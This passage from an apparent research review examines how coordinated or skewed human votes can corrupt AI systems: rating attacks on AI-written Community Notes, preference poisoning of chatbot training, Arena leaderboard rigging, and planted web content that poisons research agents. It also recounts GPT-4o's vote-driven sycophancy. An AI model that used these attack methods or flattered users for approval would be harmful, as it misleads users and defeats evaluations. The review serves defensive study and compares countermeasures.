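So far there is little sign that human writers are leaving or that raters are overloaded. Purnell found that people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. DiResta and Mantzarlis report that the share of notes stuck in Needs More Ratings has been fairly stable for three years. There is less evidence on accuracy. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited somewhat more reliable sources than people did, but a note can cite a reliable source and still be wrong.

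Human raters have stopped some errors. The Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note that referred to President Trump as a "private citizen", and contributors voted not to publish it. In another case, the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote incorrect notes about a video of a "No Kings" protest, but later caught and acknowledged the error and confirmed that the video was from 2025.

### How corrupted ratings could spread

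Miller and colleagues did not test the Community Writer against coordinated raters. The attack routes below are inferences from its design and X's quota rules, and no one has observed them in use.

The most direct attack is to get a note deleted. In the earlier example, it took nine hostile accounts to hide a note with 60 honest ratings. A new AI note may have no honest ratings, and three hostile ones could be enough to trigger its deletion. The most damaging three would probably come from accounts that appear to be on the left, in the centre and on the right, because the Deletion Model would then register early agreement that the note is bad. Unlike a note that drops back to Needs More Ratings, a deleted note cannot recover, because contributors no longer see it.

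Each deleted note would then join the list of 100 recent failures that the Recent Context Rejector uses. If a group got 20 notes about one vaccine deleted, those notes would make up a fifth of the list, and the rejector might start to treat new drafts about that vaccine as repeated mistakes. At three ratings per note, the 20 deletions would take 60 ratings.

Hostile raters could use quotas to attack independent writers. Suppose 12 of a writer's last 100 notes are Helpful and two are Not Helpful. Its hit rate is 10%, so it may submit 50 notes a day. If hostile ratings changed three of the Helpful notes to Not Helpful, its hit rate would fall to 4%. It could then submit only about 12 notes a day and would have access only to the smallest feed.

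X also cuts a writer's limit to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts are Not Helpful. Since six hostile accounts can be enough to give a new note that status, the same six might block most of a small writer's notes by rating three of them Not Helpful early. The Community Writer is less vulnerable because it can delete a failing note before it becomes Not Helpful. Small writers cannot read their ratings in real time until they qualify for the XXL feed, so such attacks would tend to increase X's already large share of AI notes.

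Manipulated ratings take longest to affect AI note writers when they act through training. The Notable Post Model learns from whether posts received a Helpful note, and one of its inputs is the record of earlier notes on the same author's posts. If a group like the five accounts in the British election kept notes off a politician's posts now, the model could learn that notes on those posts usually fail and skip the politician's next false claim. CN Grok and the Helpfulness Rejector could similarly learn that notes on a whole subject usually fail.

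A training set does not record why a note failed. A model would learn the same thing from the 51 accurate notes about the vote count in Los Angeles, none of which became Helpful, whether the raters who opposed them were sincere or organised. Ordinary polarisation may therefore distort AI writers more than any attack does. But the damage was still limited in March 2026, when 15.8% of AI writers' notes on political subjects were becoming Helpful, against 5.7% of human writers' notes, in Purnell's data.

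Coordinated raters could also run their own AI writer and use accounts on both sides to approve its notes, which could raise its quota towards 500 notes a day. They would need to produce synthetic consensus repeatedly, which would make their accounts easier to detect.

### Evidence from notes that raters help to revise

Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026, is the closest thing to a test of bad feedback. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X as saying the system decides whether each new version is "a meaningful improvement".

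In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 note versions written up to early May. Later versions scored higher than first drafts on average, so the feedback helped, but the gains varied with its source. Across 285 revisions that used contributors' suggestions, the helpfulness score rose by 0.034 less when at least one suggestion came from someone with a viewpoint score beyond ±0.5. Gains were 0.037 larger when suggestions came from the more active raters.

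These are associations, and strong partisans are not the same as coordinated attackers. The study still gives some reason to think that the makeup of a small group of raters affects what the AI writes next. The people who rated Collaborative Notes were more polarised than other raters, and the median note had only five raters.

Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that merely expressed a value judgement. An attacker would therefore have more success with plausible criticism of a good source than with complaints about bias.

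Revision creates another opportunity for manipulation, although the researchers did not test it. Each version starts with no ratings, and Grok replaces a Not Helpful version more readily than a Helpful one. A few hostile raters could perhaps force repeated rewrites of a good draft, and each rewrite would discard the honest positive ratings it had gathered. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. In the same period, 1.8% of Collaborative Notes became Helpful, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes. De and colleagues attribute the low rate largely to a shortage of ratings.

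### What limits the damage

Poisoned ratings alone cannot get an AI note published, because every new note must still pass X's scoring algorithm and its safeguards. The main danger is that AI writers stop proposing good notes. People can still write those notes, and they can bring AI writers back to a neglected subject by requesting notes. If enough users request a note on a post, the post enters the Small feed, where the Notable Post Model cannot screen it out. The Helpfulness Rejector is also more lenient when demand is high. A coordinated group could file requests too, but X gives more weight to requests from people whose earlier requests led to Helpful notes.

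The Deletion Model's grouping of ratings by viewpoint should help against open partisans, because three objections from one side are weaker evidence than one from each side. It would do less against accounts that imitate several viewpoints. The Recent Context Rejector is protected in part because it sees only 100 recent failures. The Community Writer submitted about 1,400 notes a day in June. If at least 7% of them failed, the list would turn over in about a day, and the effects of a brief campaign would soon disappear from it. X also instructs the rejector to act only on specific patterns, and shows it 100 successful notes alongside the failures.

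Li and colleagues recommend verifying that raters are distinct people, capping each account's influence and detecting coordination. These measures would protect training data as well as published notes if X applied them before using the ratings to train its models. Miller and colleagues describe no such filter for the Deletion Model, which uses live counts.

X could close part of that gap with tools it already has. It could let the Deletion Model count only ratings from randomly sampled contributors, though this would slow deletion and take more of the raters' time. It could also exempt a random 5% of notes from deletion and see how many of those marked for deletion later became Helpful. In June, that would have meant exempting about 70 notes a day. Because the Deletion Model's training code is public, outsiders could run a similar test without X's help by adding hostile early ratings to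 past notes that became Helpful and counting how many the model would have deleted.

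## User votes that train and rank AI models

Developers train AI models on preference feedback, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, and a public leaderboard ranks models by such feedback. Voters seldom have to give a reason or a source.

### How a vote changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT:

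1. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes answers to a prompt.
3. Several reward signals score each answer, for example on whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
4. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

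Votes enter at the third step. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict how people would vote on answers that nobody has rated yet. It gives each answer a score *r* and usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to match the recorded votes as closely as possible.

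Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, does not use a reward model. It scores an answer as β × ln(new probability / original probability), where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose β is 1 and the model originally gives two answers a 10% probability each. Before training, both scores are zero, so the formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. If training raises the preferred answer to 20% and lowers the other to 5%, the formula predicts that 80% of people will prefer the first.

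Each vote pushes the model in proportion to how unexpected the vote is. A vote for the preferred answer pushes the model by 0.5 at the start of training and by 0.2 once the model predicts that answer with 80% probability. A dishonest vote for the other answer pushes it the opposite way, by 0.5 at the start and 0.8 later. Replacing an honest vote with a dishonest one therefore changes the total push by 1 in both cases. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a defence on this property in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In the simple models they study, the damage a reversed vote can do depends only on β and on how different the two answers are, so a developer can calculate it before training.

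### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that letting a chatbot's users rate only what the model produces, and not write its training data, is a weak safeguard. In the paper's simulation, an attacker with an ordinary account words requests so that the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. After training on these ratings, the model also gives the false answer to other people who ask the question normally.

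The researchers used two open models with about seven billion parameters each and reported results mainly for Zephyr-7B-beta. In the standard test, they trained it on 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They then asked the model questions with two possible answers, one of which was the attacker's.

| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's answer chosen before training | Attacker's answer chosen after training |
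|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 5% | 51% to 65%, depending on the wording of the requests |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure computer code | Not comparable | 53% |

A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the attacker's answer half the time. A result of 51% or 53% therefore means that the model no longer clearly favored the right answer, while 81% means that it usually chose the false one. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

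Adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model the same way on one subject, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do not counteract them. In Community Notes, 400 honest ratings of a note protect it because they are all about that note. A chatbot, by contrast, may receive millions of honest votes but hardly any on the question an attacker has chosen.

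The attack was much weaker when people asked open questions, as they usually do. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them hostile, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after the standard 200 hostile ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model do more of what it already tends to do than to make it contradict facts it has learned.

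The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the researchers report an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. These effects are a good deal smaller than the main results, although the researchers call them comparable.

The experiment resembles a commercial system in that the attacker uses only the buttons every user has. Hillel and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5, a much stronger model, would follow the same kind of request. It gave the false answer 43% of the time, but they did not train it on the result. A commercial developer combines user votes with other reward signals, may discard repetitive ratings, and would probably notice that one account had sent 200 of them on the same subject. The experiment is therefore good evidence that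 votes can teach a model false facts as well as a tone of voice, but only weak evidence that one person could do this to a leading chatbot today.

A mathematical analysis by Nika and colleagues, cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), also gives some reason for doubt. They found that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a dataset may need many of them to mislead the training. This finding and the earlier one can both be right if changing a model's answer to one obscure question takes far fewer votes than changing its behaviour in general.

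### A bad update that nobody planned

The best-documented case of user votes harming a commercial model involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

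The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their votes probably amplified the problem. In an earlier post, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

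Users' votes can be a useful signal and still favor a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on votes | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Nobody's vote differs between the two rows. Giving the votes more weight is enough to make training favour flattery.

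OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because some of them relied on the same kind of vote. Before a release, the company gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it. Those users liked the update, but a model trained to win users' approval will generally do well on a test of that approval. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

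Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means the answer was bad. Its position seems reasonable as long as something else can overrule the votes.

Checks for fake accounts would not have helped here, because the voters were real and sincere. There were also many of them, and they leaned the same way on every subject, whereas the laboratory attacker targeted a single question, so a developer needs different defences against each.

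### Defences for training data

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would be the most direct defense against a lone attacker. If a developer counted at most five ratings per account on any subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to match the 100 hostile ratings in the news experiment. The defense would then depend on how well the developer can stop one person from running 20 accounts.

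A developer could also filter ratings by how the user obtained the answer, because the attack works only if the user steers the model into writing the false statement. Excluding ratings from conversations where the user supplied the answer's wording would stop the crudest attacks, but it would also discard some honest feedback from people who asked the model to edit their own text.

Yang and colleagues filter votes without guessing which are dishonest. Their method assumes that an attacker has reversed at most *K* votes, and removes the *K* pairs of answers where a reversed vote could do the most damage. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The researchers tested both versions on 160,000 comparisons, after reversing 30% of them, and measured how much each resulting model differed from one trained on the original votes.

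| Attack | Ordinary training | Removing the riskiest pairs | Giving them less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the votes with the most potential impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steers the model towards a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

All three figures in the second row include an extra penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The defence works very well against an attacker who targets exactly the pairs it removes, but only slightly against one with a more specific goal. It also removes honest votes, and this loss could outweigh the benefit when attackers reversed a smaller share of the votes. The researchers describe reversing 30% of votes as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice, so for most developers losing honest votes may matter more than the protection.

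The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that limits how far *K* reversed votes can shift each step of training. However, the limit given by the paper's ready-made formula is never lower than the limit for ordinary training, whatever the data, so the evidence that the defence helps comes from the experiments. For example, if every pair had the same potential impact *s* and an attacker reversed 1% of the votes, ordinary training could shift by at most 0.01*s* per step. The formula for the defended version gives a limit of about 0.03*s*, because it also has to account for the honest votes that the defence removes.

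In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on the effect of a more capable attacker, who watches the model after every update and chooses the next false rating accordingly. Such a limit, called a certificate, holds whatever the attacker does. For example, suppose a system learns the average of scores between −1 and 1, and 5% of the scores are hostile. Each hostile score can be at most 2 away from the honest average, so together they can move the result by at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.10.

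A penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero reduces the most that hostile scores can move it. With a penalty of 0.25, this maximum falls from 0.10 to 0.10/1.25, or 0.08. But the penalty also shrinks the average of the honest scores, for example from 0.6 to 0.48. Bose and colleagues use their certificates to find settings that balance these two effects.

The researchers computed certificates for 1% to 5% hostile data and applied the method to a reward model trained on HelpSteer, a public set of scored chatbot answers. Badly chosen settings made that reward model much more vulnerable. The model was linear, meaning it multiplied a fixed list of text features by learned weights and added up the results. The researchers leave larger neural networks to future work, so no developer could yet use these certificates to vouch for a chatbot.

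Another approach limits the harm from a faulty reward model, whatever caused the fault. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the smallest error in the reward model that would turn an answer from better than average to worse. Training then gives less weight to answers that a tiny error could flip in this way. In tests on a model with one billion parameters, this helped most when the reward model had learned from only 116,000 comparisons, and less when it had learned from 2.3 million. The experiments did not include malicious votes, but they suggest that the method would help most when votes are scarce, which is also when a few hostile votes would have the most influence.

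Tests that do not depend on votes can catch problems that these methods miss, if they cover the right subjects. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9% even when the researchers put false statements directly into the training data, a drop too small to alert anyone. A developer could instead compare the old and new models' answers on subjects that received unusually concentrated feedback, and check any changed answers against a trusted source.

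Detecting sycophancy requires a test that measures it. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process and would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when users' votes looked good.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known ranking of AI models by public vote is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, chosen at random. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names.

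Arena scores the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, on a scale borrowed from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

Chatbot Arena originally updated two models' scores after each vote between them. A model scoring 1,300 should beat one scoring 1,200 about 64% of the time, so with a step size of 4, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64), or about 1.4 points, for winning and loses about 2.6 for losing. The site later switched to fitting all the scores to all the votes at once, which gives more reliable estimates.

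The effect of a fake vote depends on how many real ones there are. If a new model has won 500 of 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, 50 fake votes in its favour raise its score by about 17 points. If it had won 10,000 of 20,000, the same 50 votes would raise it by less than one point.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

Arena hides the models' names so that people cannot vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that this is easy to get around. Models have characteristic vocabularies, and a simple classifier that counted how often each word appeared in an answer could tell whether it came from a chosen model more than 95% of the time. The company that owns a model has the strongest motive to cheat and could identify its answers even more reliably, because it could mark the model's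 text invisibly or keep a record of everything the model writes.

The researchers used about 1.7 million past votes, not the live site, to simulate an attacker who votes whenever the chosen model appears and otherwise abstains.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

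Moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, but pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125 because it already had 77,509 votes. The last column is the more realistic measure of effort because the attacker has to submit many prompts to find a given model. With about 130 models on the site, each appears in roughly one battle in 65.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other battles. They report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. This figure is not directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' figure of about 1,000, because Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker takes part in. Counted that way, the older attack needs tens of thousands.

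In a simulation with 20,000 battles, voting only when the target model appeared raised its rank by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. Voting in every battle still raised the model's rank by five or six places when the model never appeared. Another 100,000 votes from real users reduced the gain by only about one place.

These simulations gave the attacker some advantages, such as knowing every model's name. In a more realistic test, which used 25 models and a classifier to guess their names, the target rose three to five places on average. Most targets were smaller models ranked some way below the top, where the gaps between scores can be small.

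### Why votes on other models count

A model's score depends on whom it has beaten, so a change in one model's score carries over to others. Take four models called T, X, Y and R:

- T and X have each won 50 of their 100 battles with each other.
- X and Y have also split their 100 battles evenly.
- R has won 55 of its 100 battles with Y.

T, X and Y must all have the same score, and R is 35 points ahead of them. An attacker who wants to help T then casts 12 votes for X over Y. X has now won 62 of 112 votes against Y, which puts it 37 points above Y. T must rise with X because their record against each other is still even. R is still 35 points above Y, so T is now two points ahead of R, although nobody has cast a new vote on either of them.

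On the real site, each model has many opponents, so no single pair has this much influence. An attacker can still compute which vote in each battle would help the target most.

Unexpected results have the greatest effect on scores. With a step size of 4, a model that leads its opponent by 300 points gains 0.6 points if it wins and loses 3.4 if it loses. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM took 57,477 Arena votes and found that removing two changed which model came first. In both votes, the leading model had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

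That finding does not show that anybody cheated, or that adding any two votes would have had the same effect. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 and must have been almost level. But users and advertisers care about first place, and when the top models are that close, a few manipulated votes may be enough to change which one holds it.

### Making rigging harder

Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in August and September 2024, before publishing. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and a check for malicious users. It also threw out votes in which a model had revealed its name. After working with Huang and colleagues, it began to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. The site's operators told the researchers they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

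Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost only about $440 on a site without defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. If the site limited each account to 100 prompts, the attacker would need 450 accounts to move the second-placed model to first. Refusing to count repeated prompts looks even more expensive for the attacker, since training a classifier for each new prompt costs about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. However, Min and colleagues weaken that defence with a classifier that worked on prompts it had not been trained on. It identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers from three models on the real site.

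A site can also look for suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with those of ordinary users, as Huang and colleagues propose. This test catches attackers who vote at random when the target model is absent, but not those who follow the public leaderboard in those cases. The site could publish slightly false scores to expose attackers who copy them, but honest readers would see a less accurate ranking.

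Min and colleagues tested three further defences and found that none was enough by itself:

- Suspending people who made the same choice 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from an attack that always abstained when the target was absent. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- Huang and colleagues' test for unusual voting caught one version of the attack that votes in every battle. When the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
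- Discarding every vote against a model that had at least a 70% chance of winning still left the target with a gain of six or seven places. This filter would also discard honest surprises, which a ranking needs if it is to notice that a model has improved or become worse.

An attacker who hired enough real people could get past all of these defences. Huang and colleagues accept that no defence can stop an attacker with enough money, and aim only to make attacks more expensive.

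### Arena in 2026

The rewards for cheating have grown. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that Arena had reached $100 million in annual revenue by June 2026 and that tens of millions of people visit its site each month. Arena earns this money partly by selling analyses of its users' feedback to the companies whose models it ranks. This gives it a commercial reason to prevent vote manipulation, which would make the analyses worthless. It also means that outsiders depend on Arena to police a ranking of its own customers.

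Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Most models collect more, but the early score is the easiest to distort, as the example with 50 fake votes shows. Arena may also show new and leading models more often, so an attacker would find them sooner. Later votes would gradually reduce the distortion, but by then the launch publicity would be over.

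Arena's ranking code is public, but its data are less open than the company had planned. In an older version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company, then called LMArena, listed Sybil attacks among its concerns and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. The 2026 policy mentions releasing "a fraction of the data" and has no section on security. Keeping defences private may be sensible, but outsiders can't check unpublished votes for suspicious patterns.

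Companies can also improve their rank without fake votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in LMArena's rankings that it had tuned to appeal to voters and that differed from the version it released. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena's current rules still let a company test several unreleased versions in private and then choose one. If ten versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 15 points too high. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release, and those votes should correct most of the error.

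### The same votes, used twice

The same user votes can both rank AI models and train them. In October 2026 Arena described how it had used 5 million of its users' votes to train image-generation models. One of these models, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's image-generation leaderboard. A fake vote on Arena could therefore distort a ranking and later affect what a model produces. Models trained to please Arena's voters will also tend to do well on Arena, whether or not they have become more useful elsewhere.

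Whether votes are used to train models or rank them, the developer usually knows little about the voter, and voting takes a few seconds. A chatbot or ranking site with entry rules as strict as those of Community Notes would get far fewer votes.

Neither training nor ranking has an independent check on whether a vote is good. People can honestly prefer different answers, and penalising unusual votes would discard some experts' votes, as X's helpfulness filter can.

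When a question has an answer that can be checked, a developer need not rely on popularity. The MIT and IBM researchers also examined MT-bench, a smaller test that uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. To change the leader, they had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%, compared with 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena. Expert judges cost more and cover fewer subjects, but a developer could use them for random checks, as X could use fact-checkers.

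## Apparent consensus in the text that AI systems retrieve

Manipulated votes and faked agreement can also affect an AI system's answers through the web pages it retrieves, without changing the model.

### How an AI assistant picks its sources

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe the usual process:

1. The assistant turns the user's question into search queries.
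2. A search engine returns candidate pages.
3. A ranking model scores the pages for relevance and credibility.
4. A language model writes an answer from the selected pages and attaches citations.

Popularity can influence an AI system's answer at several points. Search engines find well-established sites more easily. On a forum, up-votes move a comment towards the top of the thread, so an assistant that reads only part of the page is more likely to see it. Finally, the text the model reads may include vote counts, review scores and the same claim repeated on several pages. Companies reveal little about how they select citations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these matters.

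Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Grok and Google's, 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. Twenty sites supplied between 21% and 71% of the citations, depending on the tool. Reddit was the most cited site on both Grok and Google's tool. On average, about eight of a tool's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish. Ownership also seems to matter, since Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited Baidu's own sites about 14 times as often as the other tools did. A site's frequent appearance in AI answers is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable.

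### Planted comments in research reports

A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different searches on a topic often lead back to the same few pages. Running many searches may therefore not protect an agent from a single bad page. They gave agents 176 questions on 11 topics, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions.

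The researchers then simulated an attack on three open agents that all used the language model GPT-4o-mini. When an agent's search returned a chosen page, the researchers' software altered the search engine's short extract from that page by adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or service. They posted nothing on the real site, and the attack had no effect unless the agent found the page by itself.

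| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the planted text | Reports that named the invented product, all runs | Reports that named it, when the agent received the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the last column. The overall success rate was 22% to 37%, or 33% to 46% when the researchers altered three pages instead of one. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but 18% to 31% of reports still named the product.

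Success also depended on the subject. Reports often recommended an invented roadside-assistance service but rarely an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

GPT-4o-mini is a small and fairly old model, so these rates may not apply to current commercial agents. The researchers could not test those agents without putting false claims on the real web, so they only counted how often the agents cited user-generated content. It made up about 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. The simulation also assumed that the planted text would stay online, although moderators might delete it. On the other hand, the text always came at the end of the page, and the researchers mention but did not test that fake up-votes could have moved it higher.

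They examined several defences:

- **Blocking user-generated content** stops this attack. It barely changed the reports' quality scores, which fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 for Co-STORM. The researchers argue that these scores do not fully capture the loss of first-hand experience.
- **Filtering out unnatural text** failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. A filter would have discarded the wrong ones.
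- **Checking the finished report** failed because a poisoned report differed from the clean version by only a sentence or two.
- **Asking a language model to screen each user-written page** would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. The researchers did not measure how many planted comments it would catch.

### Tests on live search tools

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested commercial assistants on data voids, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable information. They invented 56 subjects, published one harmless page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source.

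The site that hosted the page mattered most. Pages on an established site appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that search engines had to find on their own never appeared. False claims attached to breaking news did best, and those tied to questions that already sounded like conspiracy theories did worst. Pages with features meant to attract AI citations did no better than pages without them, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

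Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on their ten search tools. Eight cited posts about an invented concept within a week, but only three cited posts that took a side on a subject people already discussed. Across all the subjects in this test, 17.5% of answers cited a planted post and only 7.5% repeated one of its distinctive claims.

Publishing many posts did little to make up for using a site that the tools rarely or never cited. Liu and colleagues published five pairs of matching articles, with one article in each pair on a site that the tools cited often and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared first. On one rarely cited site, it took 20 posts to get any citation, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site got none within a week.

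More posts on an often-cited site led to more citations, with diminishing returns. One post produced 24 citations and 20 posts produced 128. Each number of posts used a different invented topic, so some of the increase may come from the topics. In a longer run, one assistant was still citing posts four days after they were deleted.

These tests are good evidence that a single page can fill a data void, but much weaker evidence that someone could change an assistant's answer about vaccines or a presidential election, where it would find many competing sources.

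### Real campaigns and what sellers promise

Forum posts can mislead an AI assistant even without a coordinated campaign. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

The best-documented campaign concerns r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. In 2026 its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators blamed companies that were posting there to influence chatbots' answers. Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* and the OECD incident entry *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describe the same campaign. But Jacobs relies on the moderators, and the OECD entry summarises a news article, so the three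 accounts provide little independent confirmation. The moderators are well placed to recognise spam, but their complaint does not establish that any chatbot's answer changed.

Reddit says it removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day and has cut users' exposure to spam by 20%, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). These figures suggest that vote manipulation is common. They do not count the fake votes that Reddit misses or measure how many fake votes affect an AI answer.

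Firms now sell this influence as "generative engine optimisation". Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, some of which claimed hundreds of clients, at prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Much of what they offer is ordinary marketing, such as monitoring chatbot answers about a brand. The client numbers are self-reported and do not measure results.

To test one seller, the researchers paid $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the seller had placed 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited one of them and repeated its invented details. The test clearly shows that the promotion worked once, but the technique had no competitors, and it would be harder to get a real product recommended over well-known rivals. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a harder case, in which a researcher got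 ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real products.

Political groups have a similar incentive to build networks of websites for AI systems to read. Several chatbots have cited Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and colleagues that attributes these citations to data voids, subjects that reliable outlets do not cover, rather than to copies flooding the web. If that is right, such a network gains more from covering those subjects than from repeating itself. The experiments with planted pages are consistent with this, although Guerra and colleagues did not test several coordinated sites.

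### Whether models follow a majority

When sources contradict what a model learned in training, the model may keep its own answer or adopt theirs. Researchers have studied this with versions of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing a group agree on it.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading what other models had supposedly answered. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to the wrong answer they had just read.

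| What the model read | General knowledge | Difficult science | Recall of obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| A wrong majority and one correct answer | 15% | 46% | 55% |

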